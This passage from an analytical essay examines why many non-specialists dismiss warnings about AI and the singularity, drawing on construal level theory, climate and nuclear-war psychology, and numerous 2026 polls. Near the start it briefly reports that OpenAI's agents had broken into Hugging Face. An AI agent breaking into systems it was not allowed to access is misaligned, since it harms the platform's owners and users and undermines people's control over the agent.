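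By the same reasoning, a warning is better evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after four months there and accused the top laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported 142 million views on X alone, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been giving similar warnings for years. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who was still working there, then put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10 percent. Politicians from both parties expressed alarm. This fits the judgement explanation, since a familiar warning drew this response when it came from a new messenger. But politicians in Washington were already nervous after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the number of views doesn't show how many people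 believed the warning.

Distrust of insiders also has a drawback, because they see more of AI than anyone else. Axios contrasts a mid-career manager, who uses AI as a search engine and for writing emails, with an Anthropic employee who watches it improve all day. Staff at the laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them. The manager's doubts are a reasonable response to the AI the manager has used, but that AI is always somewhat out of date.

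### People who reject the premise

Some opponents of AI have thought hard about it and refuse to discuss it on its promoters' terms. Bender rejects the premises that "AI" is a single thing, that it is inevitable, that it has promise and that it will bring unlimited productivity. She thinks enthusiasts and people who expect doom frame the subject in the same way, which draws attention away from the harm done by making and using present systems. In her view, activists who fight data centres and unions that resist the devaluing of their members' work are taking part in the debate about AI. When the business-school professor Ethan Mollick urged critics to help find out what AI can do, she answered that it wasn't her job to test companies' products for them.

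Richard Stevens, in Mind Matters, says it would be denialism to claim that AI doesn't exist or that it never improves. He argues that most critics make narrower complaints that deserve an answer. He worries that calling them denialists turns a disagreement into a feud, after which the two sides stop working together on, for example, safeguards against criminal use of AI.

Rosenberg's best answer to such critics doesn't rely on grief. It is his reply in VentureBeat to the argument that machines can't be truly creative because they lack inner motivation. He says this defines creativity by how it feels to people and ignores whether the work is original or useful. He adds that human artists could lose their livelihoods whether or not machines are truly creative, and that a society that denies this will be less prepared. Rosenberg runs an AI company, but critics can't easily dismiss him as a salesman,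 because he has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade and argued the side against AI in a 2026 debate that Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI and XR* describes.

Rosenberg's answer works against critics whose case depends on machines staying weak. It doesn't answer moral objections, since a person can think a technology is powerful and still want nothing to do with it. Those objections have no bearing on whether the forecast is right, though. A union organiser can be right about wages and data centres without knowing whether superintelligence is coming. Bender's account is good evidence that some people who refuse to engage with the subject aren't avoiding it out of fear. But she is writing about committed opponents of AI, and most people who change the subject at dinner don't hold such a position.

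### When new evidence should end the dismissal

People who discounted AI enthusiasts' forecasts turned out to be wrong about the speed of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. A listener who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done quite well. Company leaders had the most obvious reason to exaggerate, yet they were more accurate than forecasters with no such reason.

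AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

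Forecasters got some things right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were mostly close. Forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Their one big miss was on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by October 2026. A bus driver who guessed in early 2025 that AI wouldn't much change the economy in the next year and a half was also right.

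Ignoring every prediction of a revolution is a sensible rule of thumb because it is right nearly every time, but it fails when a revolution does come, which is when being right matters most. Mounk makes a similar point about people who expect AI to affect jobs no more than the steam engine did. He compares them to Thomas Malthus, whose theory of population described history well up to the time he wrote it, but not afterwards.

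So the rule is sensible only while the claim is uncheckable, past forecasts have mostly promised too much, and everyone repeating it has something to gain. By late 2026 none of this was true of the claim that AI was advancing quickly. Anybody could look up what AI had solved, recent forecasts had erred by promising too little, and people were giving up good jobs to issue warnings. A listener who had heard this news and still said that progress was mostly hype was no longer making a reasonable judgement. The same evidence has much less bearing on whether superintelligence would kill everyone, or whether self-improving machines would leave humans behind as Good predicted. A person could accept everything in Todd's review and still reasonably doubt both.

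People may keep dismissing the claim after they should have stopped, and fear needn't be the reason. Another post on Slate Star Codex describes the inoculation effect, in which hearing several weak arguments for a view makes a person immune to stronger ones. Someone who first learned of the singularity from bad films and failed predictions may ignore better evidence later.

If dismissal is a judgement, people should dismiss the singularity less when the messenger is credible and when people around them are visibly concerned, however anxious they are themselves. If it is a defence, a more believable warning is also more threatening, so the most anxious people should be the hardest to persuade. Researchers could test these predictions by measuring people's tendency to existential anxiety and later giving them all the same warning. Some would hear that it came from the head of an AI company,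 and others that it came from a more credible messenger, an engineer who had resigned to give it. Some in each group would also learn that many of their colleagues had written to a politician about AI. Changing the messenger would be the clearer test, because learning that colleagues are worried too can also calm a frightened person.

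## The view that the subject is too remote from daily life to hold attention

In January 2026 a blogger compared what happens after conversations about AI to the video game *Majora's Mask*, in which the moon will crash into Clock Town in three days. The townspeople will talk about the moon if the player brings it up, then go back to preparing for a festival. The blogger had shown musicians, teachers, military officers, marketers and a retired father what AI tools could do and how far they had come in two years. Within five minutes most were nodding, and many added their own observations. Afterwards they carried on as before. The blogger guessed that 1 or 2 percent made any big change to their lives.

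The remoteness explanation fits these listeners best. They accepted the argument and seemed to enjoy the conversation, but nothing in their daily lives reminds them of the subject. Someone busy fetching the children and getting the boiler fixed can stop thinking about superintelligence without suppressing the thought.

This is one person's impression, and nodding takes little effort. The listeners also heard mostly about tools and jobs, a milder subject than the end of the human era. The blogger's explanation is that most people follow the people around them, and few have the temperament to act on a conclusion when nobody else does.

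### Four kinds of distance

Psychological distance is how far something seems from a person's here and now. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who developed construal level theory, distinguish four kinds: distance in time, distance in space, distance from people like oneself, and doubt about whether the thing will happen. According to the theory, people picture distant events in general terms and near ones in detail. For example, someone might think of next year's holiday as a rest, but think about finding a passport and catching a train if the holiday is tomorrow.

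Climate researchers took up the idea because many of them thought the public saw global warming as somebody else's problem. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) checked this in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, using interviews with 1,822 people across Britain in early 2010.

| Kind of distance | What Britons said about climate change | What it could mean for the singularity |
|---|---|---|
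| Time | 41% said Britain was already feeling the effects | It will come long after I am dead |
| Space | 53% expected effects in their local area, 30% did not | It concerns a few laboratories in California |
| Other people | 45% expected a big impact on people like them, 32% did not | It will happen to programmers |
| Doubt | 40% thought people exaggerated its seriousness | It may never happen |

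In one survey, people saw climate change as closer to them than many commentators had assumed. Those who saw it as close were also more concerned, and the measures of distance together accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in concern. But a single survey can't show which came first, and worrying about a danger may make it seem closer. People who thought climate change would mostly hit developing countries were more prepared to cut their own energy use, which goes against the idea that closeness always helps.

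The public may not think of advanced AI as far off in time. In older American data reported in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the typical adult expected AI to reach human and then superhuman abilities soon. The survey left those terms undefined, so some people may have been picturing a better chatbot. Doubt that such AI will arrive at all may matter more than how far off it seems. When Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes for *When Will AI Transform Society?*, 82.6 percent expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs, but fewer expected artificial general intelligence or a superintelligence that nobody could control.

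Doubt fits awkwardly under remoteness, though, because a person who thinks the singularity won't happen has made a judgement about it. Remoteness is a separate explanation only if people who consider superintelligence likely, or even likely soon, still hardly think about it.

### A limited supply of attention

One reason people might not worry about the singularity is that they are already worried about other things. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004) reports an early test. Argentine farmers were given a description of two pieces of land and planned the next season's crops. They then received a forecast of La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that affects rainfall in Argentina,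 and planned again. Both times they rated how much they worried about the climate, politics, the cost of supplies and the price of crops. After the forecast they worried more about the climate and less about politics, even though Argentina was in a severe political and economic crisis at the time, in 2002.

The farmers were answering the same questions for the second time, and no comparison group repeated the exercise without seeing a forecast, so it is hard to know how much of the change the forecast caused. The forecast also made little difference to what they planted.

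The Covid-19 pandemic was a much bigger test because it gave everybody a new worry at once. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (2021) compares the answers of 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their concern about climate change had hardly fallen, and they considered it a bigger threat than the virus. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured attention separately from worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid, they paid less to climate change but didn't become less worried about it. Elke Weber, who co-wrote the Argentine study, also worked on this one.

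Attention seems to be limited in a way that worry isn't. This fits the remoteness explanation, because people can then be sincerely worried about AI when asked and hardly think about it otherwise. A survey question about worry would not show this, since the question itself brings the subject to mind.

Measuring attention directly is harder. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay on the gap between what people say about AI and what they do, notes that AI was not among the sixteen national worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey. But Gallup chose the list, so the survey doesn't show which worries Americans would have named unprompted. The essay also reports that only about 300 people marched in London that February, in what PauseAI described as the largest protest yet about AI safety. That is a tiny number, but few people march about any issue. Both examples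 also predate Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

### How silence sustains itself

People also judge what deserves attention by what others talk about, a form of social proof. If nobody at work mentions superintelligence, each employee may conclude that it doesn't matter and keep quiet, which gives everyone else the same impression.

Suppose ten colleagues are all privately uneasy about AI, but each will bring it up only after two others have. Nobody does, and an observer would think none of them cared. If two of the ten were willing to speak first, all ten would end up talking. The same amount of private concern can therefore produce either silence or a lively argument, and the silence can end suddenly.

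The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied a silence of this kind in a rural community in western Norway, which she calls Bygdaby. Her book *Living in Denial* describes the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001, when the first snow came two months late, ice fishing was impossible and the ski industry had to spend heavily to stay open. Newspapers linked the weather to global warming, and residents accepted this. Yet they did not write letters to the editor, put pressure on politicians or use less fuel, according to the publisher's summary of the book. Norgaard calls this "socially organized denial", meaning that people knew the science in the abstract but kept it out of their political, social and private lives.

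In an excerpt from the book, *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, a teacher called Kjersti describes the result: "We learn to think in parallel. It's a skill, an art of living." Norgaard explains this parallel thinking partly through the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argued that communities teach their members what to ignore, and that those things then seem naturally irrelevant. Tact also plays a part, since it often requires people to overlook things.

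Evidence from Bygdaby can support both the remoteness explanation and the anxiety explanation. One young woman told Norgaard that she didn't think about the environment much "in the everyday", although she knew it was important. Norgaard also cites the sociologist Ketil Skogen, who found that young people in rural Norway considered global environmental threats abstract and irrelevant. These people sound like the residents of Clock Town. But a woman called Vigdis said that she often got afraid, depending on how much she thought about it, and a man held his hands in front of his eyes as he explained that people want to protect themselves a bit. Norgaard emphasizes such feelings. In Eugene Weekly's *Sociologist Asks Why we Ignore Climate Chaos* (2015), she describes people weighed down by guilt, fear of the future and helplessness, who control how much they learn and avoid thinking too far ahead.

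Both explanations can be true of the same person. Vigdis might avoid the subject at first because it frightens her. After a few years of avoiding it, she might have no occasion to think about it. Her neighbours see only that she never mentions it, and they may never have been frightened by it themselves.

Bygdaby is a difficult case for the simplest version of the remoteness explanation, because the missing snow was local, visible and bad for business, and people still didn't act. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because part of what troubled the people Norgaard describes was guilt about their own comfortable way of life, and someone hearing about superintelligence for the first time has little to feel guilty about.

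### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear war is a better historical test, because few people doubted that the weapons existed or that they could destroy cities. Ordinary people lived with a danger of extinction for decades, and researchers repeatedly asked them about it.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought the nuclear danger had damaged everyone's ability to feel. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and called their shock "psychic numbing". He later extended the term to whole populations, who he said knew they could all die at any moment but lived as though they didn't know it. In Norgaard's account, this second kind of numbing comes from a crisis of meaning rather than a traumatic event. Lifton asked how anyone could be sure that anything mattered now if at any moment nothing might matter. His theory is therefore close to Becker's, and if it was right about nuclear weapons, it would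 be more plausible that anxiety explains responses to AI.

The social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies from 1945 onwards. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske calculated that people were in effect giving themselves about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet most of them seldom thought about it and worried relatively little. They overwhelmingly supported a freeze on both sides' weapons but didn't write letters, join organisations or sign petitions.

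Fiske compared them to a friend who had cancer and a one in three chance of dying from it. The friend believed she couldn't change the odds, rarely worried and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave and adaptable, others said she was denying reality, and nobody could tell from her behaviour which of them was right.

Fiske had several reasons to doubt that most people were numb. Most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, if they vote. Most also thought that nothing they did would prevent a war, and they may have been right. She suspected that alarmed researchers had assumed everyone else was alarmed too, and had then needed a theory to explain why it didn't show. In a second review, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), she concluded that the gap between how terrible people expected nuclear war to be and how mildly they responded was what one would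 expect from research on other political issues.

A follower of Lifton could reply, as Becker's followers would, that surveys miss hidden fear. Some therapists found deep fear of nuclear war in their interviews, but as Fiske pointed out, people who talk to a therapist about nuclear war aren't typical. She thought settling the matter required in-depth interviews with a representative sample, which nobody seemed to have done. Research since then has been thin. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 suitable articles published since the Cold War and described many of them as scattered, one-off studies.

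One finding in Fiske's review counts slightly against numbing. People who were anxious about nuclear war also tended to be anxious about death. If the fear of death mainly made people numb, those who felt it most should have reported less anxiety about nuclear war.

The best evidence on attention comes from *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, which ABC broadcast in November 1983. Psychologists ran dozens of studies of its effects. Afterwards people thought about nuclear war more and were much less likely to say they put it out of their minds. They became more pessimistic about surviving, and some became more worried. Within several weeks they were thinking about nuclear war no more than before the broadcast. People who hadn't seen the film also thought about nuclear war more for a time, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film. Views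 on arms control and defence spending didn't change. Some people rang an antinuclear telephone number, mostly for information, but Congress and the White House didn't receive a large number of calls.

This pattern fits the remoteness explanation well, because people's attention rose and fell with the news coverage. It doesn't rule out numbing, since people might have rebuilt their defences over the same few weeks, and some viewers did describe the film as numbing. But explaining the fading by numbing requires an extra assumption, since people also forget films that don't frighten them.

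Even antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war for only several minutes a day. They differed from most people mainly in thinking about it far more often and in believing that they could help prevent it. Their feelings about nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than the average American's.

### What should raise attention

If remoteness is the main cause, people should start to pay attention to advanced AI when it affects them directly, especially through their jobs. Arguments alone should have little effect, or an effect that fades, as that of *The Day After* did. There is less reason to expect this if anxiety is the main cause, since a closer threat should make at least some people avoid the subject more.

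The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested part of this prediction by varying how soon people were told AI could threaten jobs. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about losing work and gave their views on possible policies.

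Forecasts with nearer dates generally didn't make people more concerned or increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the fourth group, which read none, but their policy views were no different. Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers, Menon and Zhang, suggested that readers may have found that date more credible.

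If so, bringing the date forward makes the threat closer but also harder to believe. People who were unconcerned by the 2026 forecast were also right about jobs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that distance in time doesn't matter, and it fits the judgement explanation at least as well. It also shows that a short text can raise concern for a few minutes, which is compatible with the remoteness explanation as long as the concern doesn't last. Menon and Zhang didn't follow people over time, so they couldn't check whether it did.

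People with personal experience of AI seem to respond more strongly. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Those who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25 percent on average, compared with 18 percent for those who didn't. Among users in the same broad occupation and demographic group, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. Workers who used AI for core technical tasks such as programming tended to be more fearful than those who used it for writing. Workers had these fears even though the researchers found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job postings.

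Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn what AI can do by using it. That would support both the remoteness explanation, because the subject now comes up every working day, and the judgement explanation, because using AI gives people evidence about it. The cause could also run the other way, if workers who fear for their jobs practise with AI to keep them. Expecting to lose a job is also different from thinking about the singularity. If attention is limited in the way Sisco and colleagues found, a programmer worried about the mortgage may have even less left for superintelligence.

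## Do non-specialists in fact dismiss the subject?

When a pollster asks, most people say they worry that AI could transform or end humanity, whereas all three explanations assume that most people dismiss the idea. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national survey released on 30 September 2026, found that 38 percent of American adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

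Polls like this one cover the whole public, but there are too few technology workers to produce this result. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, *Technology and Its Effects*, 84 percent of Americans had never worked in the technology industry. Even if the other 16 percent had all told Quinnipiac they were concerned, about two thirds of the rest must have said so too.

### What people say when asked

Two weeks before Quinnipiac published its results, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called the risk "almost certain", 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate, a total of 63 percent. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 percent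 saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15 percent who gave no estimate. Some of those who answered "almost certain" may have meant only that AI almost certainly could destroy humanity, not that it almost certainly will.

Landymore's title claims more than the poll showed, since the poll measured what people thought of the risk and not how frightened they were. For *AI* (2026), YouGov asked 1,099 Americans between 31 March and 2 April to choose words for how they felt about advances in AI. They could choose several, and 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned", 38 percent "skeptical" and 23 percent "scared". Only 11 percent chose "indifferent".

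CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not to stop it. The results of the other two polls seem to conflict on this point, mainly because the polls offered different choices. Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, and 48 percent wanted a pause while 31 percent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent preferred to slow down, while only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Many people who choose a pause may only want development to slow down.

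The wording of the risk question probably matters as much. Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially" happen, and 73 percent were concerned. YouGov asked 2,177 adults between 18 February and 1 March 2026 about a stronger claim, that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 41 percent were concerned. Quinnipiac also asked seven months later and specifically about AI, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the wording.

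Asking people about a danger also suggests to them that it is worth worrying about. Having them choose among several dangers reduces this problem. In Britain, the share who put robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction was 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in 2023, according to YouGov (2023). The most common choices in 2023 were nuclear war at 55 percent, climate change at 38 percent and pandemics at 29 percent. Americans gave similar answers in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where 55 percent of 1,128 adults chose nuclear war and 34 percent chose climate change.

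These lists have the opposite fault, because somebody who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of ending humanity, but that three other dangers are worse, won't choose AI. Asking for a number avoids this. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes earlier work in which it asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was around 15 percent, so about half of them gave a figure at least that high. The median is three times the 5 percent that AI researchers have given in surveys. People who are unused to estimating small probabilities often give numbers that are too high, so the 15 percent shouldn't be taken literally, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public thinks the idea is nonsense.

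Advocates seem to have expected less concern than this. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on reducing the risk from AI, called its article on such findings *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. It also considered some of the public's other fears misplaced, such as extinction by asteroid, which it thinks is extremely unlikely. Some people who express concern about AI may therefore tend to worry about any disaster a pollster mentions.

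### Fearing AI without expecting a singularity

People can think AI might destroy humanity without believing what Good or Vinge wrote. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who expects a terrorist to design a virus with a chatbot has reason to fear for human survival even without superintelligence.

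Most people accept that machines can become more intelligent than humans. In YouGov's February survey, 19 percent of Americans thought a technology had already done so, 46 percent thought it likely to happen eventually, and only 23 percent thought it unlikely. But "eventually" could mean 2200, and YouGov's spring poll suggests that the public expects slow progress. Each respondent compared AI with professionals at a random 15 of 22 tasks, both now and in ten years.

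| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 17% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Average of all 22 tasks | 19% | 23% |

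A decade of progress added about four percentage points to the average. A third of Americans expected AI to be worse than professionals at scientific research even in 2036. Kurzweil would say that they are assuming linear progress, although they expect very little progress at all. Some people may have used the questions to express dislike of AI, or given the same answers twice to finish sooner. Even so, these figures are the clearest sign in any of the polls that non-specialists reject the singularity, in the sense that they doubt machines will soon surpass humans at most kinds of work.

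This doubt fits the judgement explanation well, because people who have watched a chatbot make silly mistakes have some reason to expect more mistakes. It also fits the anxiety explanation, because believing that machines will stay inferior protects a person's sense of human significance. The pattern of answers counts slightly against anxiety. People protecting human uniqueness should deny progress mainly in the arts and moral decisions, and admit it in tasks that few people feel strongly about. But respondents expected almost no progress in translation and software either. They expected the most in diagnosing illness, where better machines would help keep them alive.

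### Concern and priority

Concern about AI hardly affects which issues people consider important. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

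Expecting AI to end humanity had almost no bearing on whether voters gave it priority. Of all voters, 27 percent expected extinction, and 25 percent expected it but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves 2 percent who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. Since 6 percent of all voters ranked it there, 4 percent must have done so without expecting extinction. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction and about 5 percent of those who didn't. The original figures are rounded, so the true difference could be zero.

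"Don't care" in Jain's title is too harsh, because people can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters between 9 and 13 July, 45 percent ranked the cost of living first or second, and 30 percent ranked political corruption there. AI got 4 percent, the same as taxes. Abortion and gun rights got 2 percent each, yet Americans clearly don't dismiss abortion. Someone who expects AI to end humanity in some later century may also reasonably want help with the rent first.

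The questions can be arranged by how much they ask a person to accept:

| What people said in 2026 | Who was asked, and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| I am concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Adults, results released 30 September (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September (The Express Tribune) | 63% |
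| I am concerned that a technology will end the human race | 2,177 adults, 18 February–1 March (YouGov) | 41% |
| AI will probably cause human extinction | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June (Jain) | 27% |
| AI is one of the country's two biggest issues | 1,004 likely voters, 9–13 July (Puck) | 4% |

An advocate who quotes the first row and a sceptic who quotes the last can both be accurate. Comparisons between rows are approximate because the samples and dates differ, but the drop at the bottom is far too large for those differences to explain.

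The simplest explanation of the drop is that AI's effects seem remote to people. In YouGov's spring poll, 61 percent of Americans thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19 percent thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects themselves. They point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but did not oppose one in software engineering or manufacturing, the two that AI has affected most.

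The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it surveyed mostly the same people twice. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 percent in February–March to 61 percent in June–July, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error. Data centres also bring noise and possibly higher electricity bills, so people may oppose them for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

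### Inside and outside the technology industry

In YouGov's February survey, people who had worked in the technology industry were hardly more concerned about the danger than the public was. The gap should have been much larger if lack of interest in technology made people dismiss the danger.

| Concerned that a technology will end the human race? | All adults | Have worked in technology |
|---|---|---|
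| Very or somewhat concerned | 41% | 43% |
| Not very or not at all concerned | 45% | 51% |
| Not sure or no answer | about 14% | about 6% |

People who had worked in technology differed mainly in being more likely to have an opinion. Among respondents with an opinion, 48 percent of adults overall were concerned, compared with 46 percent of those who had worked in technology. The extra "not sure" answers among adults overall fit the remoteness explanation, although some could come from people who don't want to think about the question.

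Having worked in technology is a loose category that could include people who know little about AI. People who know a lot about AI may be more worried than the rest. In a YouGov survey of 1,110 American adults from late 2024, described by MarketingProfs, 36 percent were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and people who are already worried may read more about AI, so this doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worry.

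The gap between the public and at least some of the people who build AI is much wider on how fast it will improve. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In YouGov's spring poll, only 28 percent of Americans expected AI to be better than professionals at scientific research even ten years later. Amodei knows the technology far better than most Americans, but he also runs a company that gains from such forecasts.

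Some non-specialists don't use AI at all, but this doesn't mean they are avoiding the subject. In March 2026, 27 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they had never used AI tools, down from 33 percent in April 2025. In Annenberg's summer survey, 21 percent had not used AI in the previous month. Of these non-users, 53 percent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, 28 percent only a little, and 19 percent nothing at all. Fifty-four percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Many non-users therefore have an opinion of AI, and that opinion may be why they don't use it. The 47 percent who had heard little or nothing about AI can hardly be dismissing claims they have barely come across.

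### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, several people in the AI industry gave unusually blunt warnings. Jacob Coxon said when he resigned from Anthropic that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, gave his estimate of the risk of extinction, and Dario Amodei published a long essay asking the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Landymore reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Public First began polling for Politico days later.

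The high figures in that poll and in Quinnipiac's therefore come from a month when the subject was all over the news. To measure how much the warnings changed opinion, we need answers to the same question from before and after them, and such pairs are scarce. Our World in Data, a research site that publishes long-run statistics, points out that most surveys of opinion on AI cover only a single moment. For example, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64 percent of Americans thought so, but that figure alone can't show whether they had thought so in August.

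Quinnipiac did repeat one question, which asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm than good and 34 percent expected more good than harm, little different from the results in March. But the warnings were about extinction, and a person could become more afraid of that without changing their view of how AI affects their daily life.

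In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. AI risk was prominent in the news that spring. By the end of 2024 the total had fallen from 46 to 36 percent, even though AI had improved a great deal. The drop resembles what happened after *The Day After*, when people thought less about nuclear war as the publicity faded, although YouGov measured concern, not attention. Two surveys are too few to be sure of a pattern.

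When YouGov returned to the question in September 2026, the answers had split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives had been concerned in 2023. Now 61 percent of liberals were, but only 44 percent of conservatives. (Conservatives may have become less concerned by 2024 and then more concerned again, which these two dates would not reveal.)

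The September warnings can't be the whole cause of the split. In YouGov's February survey, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were already concerned that a technology would end humanity. An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological research online, found that overall concern about AI did not differ significantly by political alignment. Age, sex and other personal characteristics together explained only 8 percent of the variation. The studies measured different things, but if both are right, AI became more partisan recently. Many voters still agree across party lines. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk.

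One likely reason for the split is that people judge warnings by who gives them. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious (2026) tested an argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Trump was playing down such fears at the time. This supports the judgement explanation, and social proof in particular, since people were following figures on their own side. Existential anxiety is a poor explanation for the split because liberals and conservatives both face death. Anyone who favours it would have to explain why liberals' psychological defences weakened in three years while conservatives' did not.

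But distrust of the industry doesn't necessarily lead people to dismiss the subject. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about human survival. Since these figures add up to 147 percent, at least 47 percent of Americans must have been in both groups, which is at least 63 percent of those who distrusted AI leaders. Some were probably concerned because of their distrust, since a dangerous technology is more worrying in the hands of people one doesn't trust. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

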